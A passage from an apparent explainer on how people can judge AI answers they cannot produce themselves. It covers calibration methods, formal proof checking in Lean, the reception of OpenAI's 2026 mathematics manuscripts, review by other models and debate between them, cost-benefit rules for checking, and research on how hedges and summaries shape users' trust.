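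0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but it hardly helps the woman. The average is also over possible choices of the 99 questions, so her coverage with any one choice could easily be three percentage points higher or lower. And a set with only one answer doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right, because the guarantee applies to sets of all sizes taken together.

It also requires new questions to resemble the old ones. If the pharmacist's 99 questions all came from a general clinic and she now works in a heart clinic, the new scores may tend to be higher, and the ranking argument fails. Free-text answers are harder to handle because someone has to list the possible answers first, and the set can't include a right answer that isn't on the list.

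### When nobody knows the answers

All these methods depend at some point on questions with known answers:

| Method | Use of known answers |
|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Finding how often answers stated at 95% are right |
| Comparing several answers | Finding how often answers with a given entropy are wrong |
| Reading activations | Training the probe |
| Rewarding accurate confidence | Marking every answer during training |
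| Conformal prediction | Setting the cut-off |

Developers often have no answer key for the questions where a superhuman answer would be most useful, so they have to tune a method on easier questions and hope it still works on harder ones. The resulting confidence figures will probably be too high, because models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions and Damani's reward lost much of its benefit when the subject changed.

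*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting a strong model with a weaker one that is better calibrated. Such pairs are common because post-training often makes a model both more capable and more overconfident. In the paper's example, a strong model estimates the chance that an investment will double. It says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, an average of 40%. A weaker model, known to be calibrated, always says 50%. The two averages can't both be right, so the method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, raising the strong model's estimates to 20% and 80%. This lowers its expected Brier score by 0.01, whatever the true rates in the two halves, as long as they average 50%.

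On multiple-choice tests with small models, the method reduced calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks. It can't help when both models are wrong but their probabilities are consistent with each other. It also assumes that the weaker model is calibrated on the questions being asked. Kong and colleagues show that the method can tolerate some error in the weaker model, but nobody can measure that error on superhuman questions.

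Testers can also use hard questions whose answers will become known later. They could ask a model to forecast the results of 200 clinical trials, wait a year and check the forecasts. If the model gave each forecast 90% confidence but only 150 came true, a user could read its next 90% as about 75%. This assumes that the model is equally overconfident about questions whose answers never become known, and that developers haven't replaced it in the meantime. Forecasts also mainly test how well a model handles missing information, not whether it can tell that its reasoning has gone wrong, which a difficult calculation would test.

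Formally checked proofs allow tests that come closer to superhuman work. A program such as Lean can confirm a proof that no mathematician could have found, so testers can compare a model's forecast that it will prove a conjecture with whether it does, as in the study of 100 open conjectures. They can't score its confidence that the conjecture is true unless a proof or disproof is found. Applying the results outside mathematics also requires assuming that a model's calibration on proofs predicts its calibration on, say, drugs, where sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong conclusion because nobody has measured a relevant enzyme.

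Withheld results are probably the best of these tests for the woman's question. A hospital could withhold its unpublished records of rare drug combinations, ask the model how likely each combination was to cause harm, and compare its answers with what happened to the patients. The hospital would have to assume that the results had not leaked into the model's training text. It would also have to include every patient who took each combination, because doctors are more likely to write up cases of harm. Even then, the records would cover only combinations its patients had taken, and applying the test's findings to the woman's pair would mean assuming that her pair is no harder to judge than those.

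## How people can check work they could not have produced

A well-calibrated confidence figure shows how often answers of a certain kind are right, but somebody has to check a particular answer to find out whether it is right. The checker doesn't have to be able to produce the answer, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

### Where checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Someone could find the two prime factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. Nobody knows how an ordinary computer could factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in a reasonable time, but it can multiply them in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a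 completed sudoku takes 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, however hard it was to solve.

Computer scientists call a problem NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to it. Most experts think computers can't quickly solve every NP problem, but no one has proved this.

Some research mathematics works the same way. Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum conjectured that a certain weighted measure of surface area is below 2 for every convex shape, in any number of dimensions. While GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was compiling its list of open conjectures for Khaitan and colleagues, it found that a cube in enough dimensions is a counterexample. For a cube with sides of length 2a in d dimensions, the measure is

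2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1)

where erf is a standard function that spreadsheets provide. With d = 9 and a = 2.4, this comes to about 2.01, so the conjecture is false. A checker needs about half a page of calculus to confirm the formula and a minute to work out the number.

Some claims are much harder to check than others. One counterexample can refute a conjecture, but confirming that a chess move is the best one available requires examining the alternatives and the replies to them, which is most of the work of finding the move.

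People can check some answers directly, such as a pair of factors or a completed grid, but "safe at half the usual dose" comes with no evidence to check. If the woman's AI system had cited a case report, her pharmacist could have looked it up. That would have confirmed what the report found, but not that the system had considered every other report.

The results of long-range advice come too late to serve as a check, and they depend partly on luck. Suppose a system advises a town to build a tramway to revive its centre over 20 years. If good plans of this kind succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 50%, success multiplies the odds that the plan was good by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises a 50% chance to only about 55%.

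Even waiting doesn't help people check value judgements. A family may have to decide whether a dying father should have a treatment that adds a few months of life and a lot of pain. Doctors can check how many months it usually adds, but no calculation can confirm that the months are worth the pain. A system with superhuman medical knowledge could therefore settle only part of the question.

### What Lean guarantees

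A written proof is usually easier to check than to find, but reading a long one is slow, and readers miss errors. In formal proof checking, a program such as Lean checks the proof instead. A mathematician or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise language. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so people can accept a proof that none of them could have found.

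They still have to look for missing steps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step that isn't yet proved. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can compile even when its central theorem depends on a placeholder further back. An author could also add a false axiom. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom and placeholder a theorem depends on. Khaitan and colleagues report that their 13 files, about 13,000 lines, contain no placeholders and that their main theorems use only the three standard axioms of classical mathematics.

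Unchecked assumptions are a more serious limitation. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, which still lacks much of geometric analysis. When a proof needed a result that Mathlib lacked, Khaitan and colleagues added it to the theorem as an assumption. In two linked problems about magnetic fields, for example, Lean confirmed that the conclusion follows from a compactness lemma, which guarantees that certain sequences of functions have a limit. Lean did not confirm the lemma itself, so somebody has to establish it by other means.

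One file concerns a conjecture that the model failed to solve. It reduces the conjecture to two unproven conditions about whether certain quantities are positive or negative. The file passes Lean's checks, so someone who knew only that could mistake it for a solution.

### The gap between the formal statement and the intended one

Lean also cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. Two badly worded problems that Khaitan and colleagues excluded from their results illustrate this.

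One of these problems was the claim that, for every value of a number a outside a given range, any function satisfying a certain equation and some other conditions must be quadratic. The model chose a = 0, which is outside the range and turns the equation into 0 = 0. The function ½(x² + y²) + x⁴ then satisfies it but isn't quadratic. The other problem concerned generalised surfaces that can have several layers in the same place. The original conjecture required the number of layers to be a whole number, but the researchers' version omitted this condition. The model built its counterexample from infinitely many parallel planes, nearly all of which counted as a fraction of a layer.

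Lean accepted both proofs because each was correct for the problem as worded. Mistakes like these can enter when someone writes down the problem or when someone translates it into Lean. To catch translation errors, the researchers had one AI model turn each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the written problem. This exposed two errors in an earlier draft. All 13 final files passed the check, including the two with badly worded problems, presumably because the Lean versions matched the wording.

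Translation errors are common even among specialists. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote 50 theorems from a leading journal in Lean by hand and reviewed them, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. They also found seven other cases where the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections by 2 October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

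Formal checking nevertheless leaves people much less to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page paper claiming a major advance on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the main result takes nine lines to state in Lean and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, leaving little room for mistranslation. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement. The project's main theorem depends on a network of 227 items, from which a program selected 14 for people to compare with their intended meaning.

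Those people still need to know the subject. Someone who didn't understand the equation in the first badly worded problem would not have noticed that a = 0 removes its content.

Formal proofs are also becoming easier to produce. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had written accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in the *Annals* dataset. Human experts have to check the rest of mathematics by reading it.

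### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems that they had already solved but whose answers they had not published. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that even after the official results came out, it was too early to tell how many problems AI systems had solved without human help.

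OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and posted its proofs on 14 February. Six days later, the company said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, based on experts' comments, it believed at least five were very likely correct. Several others were still under review. It had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

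The organisers of First Proof already knew a solution to every problem, an advantage that people checking new discoveries lack. OpenAI helped its model in small ways, such as suggesting that it retry promising approaches, and for some problems people chose the best of several attempts. The results therefore don't show how reliable a single unassisted proof would have been.

### The 722 manuscripts

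On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as new results on open problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

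The release included results at different stages of verification. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), OpenAI's repository listed Lean formalisations for about 42% of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted only 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, as having code that guarantees logical consistency. The two figures may count different things. Leech and colleagues noted a few days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended ones. At least one did not fully match. *LeanReviewBench* reports that the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits this condition, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

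Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and, in one case, updating a citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics.

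Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to an internal audit, citing OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, drawing on Scientific American.

Formal checking is good at catching sign errors. When Khaitan and colleagues formalised one of their proofs, they found a wrong sign in one of its formulas. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that an error had spread to dependent papers and told Retraction Watch that he expected more. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean.

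A spot check would probably have missed the problem. If someone had picked 50 of the 722 manuscripts at random, the chance that none of the three withdrawn ones was among them is

(672 × 671 × 670) / (722 × 721 × 720) ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. For a 95% chance of picking at least one of the three, the sample would have had to include 456 manuscripts. Even these figures are optimistic, because the sign error was in only one manuscript. Someone who read a dependent paper and took the construction on trust might have seen nothing wrong with it. The chance that a sample of 50 included the manuscript with the error is only 50/722, or about 7%.

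Reviewers could do better by starting with the manuscripts that others depend on. One paper claims to settle whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues found that its 62-page proof relies on two other new papers from the same release that no one had confirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

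Human reviewers also struggled with the volume of material. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he considered seven notable, and that only one of those had been verified in Lean. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

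OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the earlier ones public. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, although it cited The Conversation as saying that some corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain possibly serious errors.

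Sutherland also wants OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the published families represent roughly 9% of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model reported failure on the rest or wrote thousands of false proofs that OpenAI filtered out. If it wrote many false proofs, its claim to have proved something would be very weak evidence without a separate check.

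### Verified and understood

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the model's proof is meant to show that in three dimensions the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity grows without limit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

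Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a later preprint arguing that parts of the written proof do not faithfully match their Lean versions. If that is right, Lean may have verified something other than the written argument. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied. Formal checking cannot settle that dispute, because it does not show where a proof came from.

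Even a flawless proof may teach people little. After the announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter about AI companies using open problems to test their models. As Hindustan Times summarised it, they feared that the practice could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed the letter. People who know only that the equations can break down still lack an explanation they could apply to other equations.

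OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem had a better outcome. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal model disproved a long-standing conjecture about it. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers by other researchers that built on the result.

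The August announcement covered ten new results, each with a Lean proof, and OpenAI accepted responsibility for their correctness. This partly meets Koskinen's requirement that somebody answer for the work, but she also requires that they understand it.

Some mathematicians expect the larger October release to lead to understanding too. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said it marked a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, according to Infobae. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reported that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted saw the release as the start of a process and said people would need time to understand the results.

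A person may be able to act on a verified answer without understanding it, but understanding helps when circumstances change. If the woman's pharmacist knows that half the antifungal dose is safe because one liver enzyme still has enough capacity, he can see that a third drug affecting the same enzyme might make it unsafe. He would have to check the new combination from scratch if he knew only that a reliable source had approved the original two drugs.

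### Looking for contradictions

Most questions outside mathematics have no formal proof. A checker can still look for contradictions among a system's answers, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Suppose a system gives a 5% chance that a drug will harm a patient within one year and, in another conversation, a 3% chance that it will harm her within five years. Anyone harmed within one year is also harmed within five, so even a checker who knows nothing about the drug can be sure that at least one of these figures is wrong.

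Contradictions can also show the minimum size of an error. If a system gives a 70% chance that a combination is safe and separately a 50% chance that it isn't, the two figures add up to 120% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be wrong by ten percentage points or more, though the checker can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

This method also works for some value judgements. A checker may not know the right sentence for a burglar, but can ask the system about two cases that are identical except that one defendant has an extra previous conviction. If the system recommends a shorter sentence for that defendant, its answer contradicts a principle that most people accept.

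These tests work best in separate conversations. If both questions are in the same conversation, the model can adjust one answer to fit the other without making either more accurate. Passing is also weak evidence, because a model can make the same error consistently. Semantic entropy misses such errors for the same reason.

### Debate between models

AI researchers have also proposed having two models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Each model wins by convincing the judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The judge may then need to decide only one small point.

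For example, two sides might accept the same starting figures for a 1,024-step calculation but disagree about the result. The judge asks each for its figure after step 512. If the figures match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. Each further question halves the range, so after ten questions the two sides are disputing a single step. The judge can check that step without being able to follow the whole calculation.

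This procedure works only if the dispute breaks down into definite claims and at least one side knows where the other is wrong. If both models learned the same false fact about an enzyme, neither will challenge it. An argument about a tramway may come down to how people will live in 20 years, and the procedure doesn't help the judge decide that. In such cases, the more persuasive model may win. Goldman's warning about smooth expert witnesses applies here too, especially when the models argue better than any person.

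### Asking a second model

Asking another model to review an answer is simpler and can work well. The models that reviewed the *Annals* theorems found 11 mistakes that human specialists had missed. In research described earlier, Tan and colleagues found that a model from another family seldom repeated the errors that the first model made consistently.

Reviews of proofs have been less reassuring. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript by Q. Tang, written with AI assistance, that claimed to prove a 2022 conjecture. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and another OpenAI system, Codex, reviewed it. OSVerify, a reviewing system that also runs on leading AI models, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and ChatGPT and Codex carried out three more reviews without finding a problem. OSVerify then found a second error, which invalidated the new version.

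In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify also found a significant mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revision. These case studies show that several reviews that find no errors can be poor evidence that work is correct when the reviewers are similar to one another or to the author. They don't show how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms.

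The explanation may be correlated errors, which two sources tend to make on the same questions. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of serious errors. If reviewers miss errors independently, three of them will all miss a given error with a probability of

0.4³ = 6.4%

Now suppose that some errors are easy for all the reviewers and others are hard for all of them. Each reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors, which make up 62.5% of the total, and 10% of the hard ones, which make up the rest. This still averages 60%, but the chance that all three miss an error is now

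0.625 × 0.1³ + 0.375 × 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Twelve reviewers would all miss about one error in 60,000 if their misses were independent, but about one in nine with the correlated misses. Adding more reviewers of the same sort therefore helps much less than adding a different sort of check, such as Lean, an experiment or a specialist who has not seen the AI's reasoning.

A weaker reviewer can also object to correct work that it cannot follow. In the Information Age article, GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination" when the writer asked it about the October manuscripts. The objection could be a valuable warning or the model's own mistake, and finding out which requires a further check.

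### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and money, so nobody can check everything. A simple rule is to check when

chance of error × loss × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, c the chance that a check catches the error, and K the cost of the check. The expected loss is pL without a check and pL(1 − c) + K with one, so the check is worthwhile if pcL is greater than K.

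Imagine that a small firm asks an AI system whether a contract exposes it to a penalty of $50,000. If the answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a lawyer would catch 60% of such errors, the lawyer's check is worth

2% × $50,000 × 60% = $600

The firm should pay for the check if it costs $400, but not if it costs $900.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the lawyer also objected to 5% of correct answers, and each mistaken objection cost the firm $2,000 in negotiation, the expected cost would be 98% × 5% × $2,000 = $98. The check would then be worth $502.

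A cheap check can make an expensive one unnecessary, but only if the checker tends to make different errors from the AI. Suppose the firm first has a second model check the answer, and it finds no error. Assume that this model never flags a correct answer and that the lawyer still catches 60% of any remaining errors. If the second model catches 60% of the first one's errors, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 2% to about 0.8%, and the lawyer's check is then worth about $240. If the second model shares most of the first one's errors and catches only 10%, the chance stays near 1.8%, and the lawyer's check is worth about $540.

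The rule can also work badly when one party pays for checking and others bear the losses from errors. OpenAI would have had to pay to formalise the rest of its October results before publishing them. It published without doing so, which left mathematicians with much of the work of finding errors and the risk of building on false results.

The rule's greatest weakness is that it needs an accurate estimate of the chance of error. If the AI in the contract example puts its confidence at 99.9% and the firm believes it, the lawyer's check seems to be worth only $30. If such answers are wrong 10% of the time, the check is worth $3,000. Overconfidence therefore discourages checking where checking is most useful, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about open conjectures show how large that overconfidence can be. The system's record on similar questions would give a better estimate, provided it includes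 enough of them.

Sometimes a rough estimate is enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose the woman would value avoiding serious heart damage at $500,000, and her pharmacist has an even chance of catching a dangerous error. Even if the AI system had only a 0.1% chance of being dangerously wrong, asking the pharmacist would be worth 0.1% × $500,000 × 50% = $250, far more than the cost of a ten-minute phone call.

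## How uncertainty reaches, or fails to reach, the person who decides

The woman will phone her pharmacist only if something makes her doubt the AI system's answer. Suppose the system has a well-calibrated confidence of 80% in its advice but replies only "Yes, at half the usual dose". She never learns that it was unsure. The system might also express the 80% in words too vague to convey it, or someone summarising the answer might leave it out. Even if she reads a clear warning, she may still follow the advice without phoning.

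### What readers infer when they see no figure

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned internally to its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

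The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but readers got little of it from the explanations.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which readers had no reason to expect. That choice doesn't explain why readers were so much worse than the models at spotting doubtful answers.

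In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. But it also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So the paragraph about liver enzymes could have reassured the woman just by making the answer longer.

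*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning can have a similar effect. Steps such as reconsidering evidence and revising an assumption look like human deliberation, so people who already think the system knows more than they do may see them as a reason to defer to it. Some products show only a smaller model's summary of the reasoning, or a label such as "evaluating".

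The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons. It reports no experiment of its own, but cites research in which specific explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. The recommendation has a drawback, because stated reasons sometimes contain something a pharmacist can check, such as a case report.

### Hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people answering eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half the answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

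People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often, and answered correctly more often, than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Making people more sceptical could still help, because half the answers were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges might do more harm than good.

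When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

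Kim's participants could consult any source they liked, which may be why hedges improved their answers. A warning is more useful to someone who can check another source. The woman can't work out the right dose herself, but she can ask a pharmacist.

Small differences in phrasing can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with various openings:

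| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Hardly anyone relied on the answer marked "not 100% sure", though the phrase is literally true of someone who is 99% sure. A model that used it to be accurate would make people reject good advice. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

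### Words and numbers

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that readers interpret "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in broadly similar ways but disagree about "possible", which some take to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. Language models interpret these words much as people do, but their prior beliefs about a statement distort their reading more than people's do. This could cause errors when one AI system passes on another's "likely".

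Climate scientists and intelligence analysts try to solve the problem by fixing what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies use different scales:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
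| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". A language model has probably read documents that use each scale, and its users may know neither. Printing the number beside the word avoids the problem.

Both professions also separate the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence for it. The IPCC bases its confidence in a finding on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how much experts agree. US analysts have to explain the basis for their uncertainty and, where appropriate, say what new information would change it. A 3% risk estimated from 10,000 patient records and a 3% risk from one case report look identical, but the next case should change the second estimate far more.

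Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with official statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one experiment, people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

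Across four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the source, but the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range had no significant effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in which ranges around COVID-19 statistics may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers but didn't affect trust in their source.

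These comparisons favour numbers partly because the verbal statement, "somewhat higher or lower", was vague and left readers to imagine how wrong the figure might be. The single word "estimated" had the opposite fault, because it made the number seem no more uncertain than giving no warning did.

A range alone may not be enough either. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its width, people's sense of how uncertain the number was didn't clearly change. Readers noticed the range, but they may not have been able to tell whether it was wide without something to compare it with. It is also unclear whether people would forgive an AI system's uncertainty as readily as a statistical office's.

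### Limits that disappear in summaries

An answer may pass through several summaries before anyone acts on it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound broader:

- A statement about particular patients becomes a general one. "Most patients in the trial improved" turns into "the drug helps patients".
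- The past tense becomes the present, so "the drug reduced pain" turns into "the drug reduces pain".
- A description becomes advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. Many more of the summaries did:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
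| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking three of these models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, so users who asked for accuracy may have felt safer than they should have. The choice of model mattered more than the request. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. For example, if half of the experts' summaries had one, about 83% of the AI summaries would too.

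Some of these changes are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a change of tense alone could count against a summary. But a missing detail can matter to a patient. If a trial of the antifungal excluded people with heart disease, changing "the drug was safe in the patients studied" to "the drug is safe" makes the result appear to apply to the woman when it doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their latest summaries in March 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

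The risk of losing a warning also grows with each summary. If each summary has a 70% chance of keeping the warning about heart disease, the chance that the warning is still there after three summaries is 0.7³, or about 34%.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Access to an AI's answer can also change whether people notice their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to AI advice, which was almost always wrong.

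Participants chose whether to see the advice in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last. In three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
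| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no money | 812 in all | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 843 in all | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 853 in all | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Experiment 3 without money, people working alone answered 28% of all the questions asked correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined 32%. With AI advice, they answered 11% correctly and 87% incorrectly, and declined 2%. The advice led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, and it must also have replaced some right answers they would have given alone.

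Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was involved, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for those with AI. Declined questions can't explain the gap, because even if people working alone had reported zero confidence on every question they declined, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often in Experiments 2 and 3, and those with AI gave more right answers in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. In Experiments 3 and 4, those with AI also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule in Experiment 3, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone working alone and nothing for someone who declined every question.

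These experiments don't measure how accurate AI systems usually are. The researchers picked questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible use of a reliable tool. Three stronger models they tried all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If the advice had usually been right, giving up "I don't know" would often have been reasonable. The experiments also didn't test whether people would give it up as readily in that case.

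The experiments didn't test safeguards such as uncertainty labels or competing answers, as IBM Think points out in an article on the paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They also don't establish why people stopped declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel ready to respond with less knowledge.

In research on human advisers, people typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's opinion. A notice from the University of Milano-Bicocca, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), describes a study in which people used advice less than they could have. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants were more confident in their own answers than in the AI's. The gap depended on whether the display marked uncertainty for the whole answer, for relations within it or for individual words. So the same interface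 might need to make some users more cautious and others less.

### Automation bias among doctors

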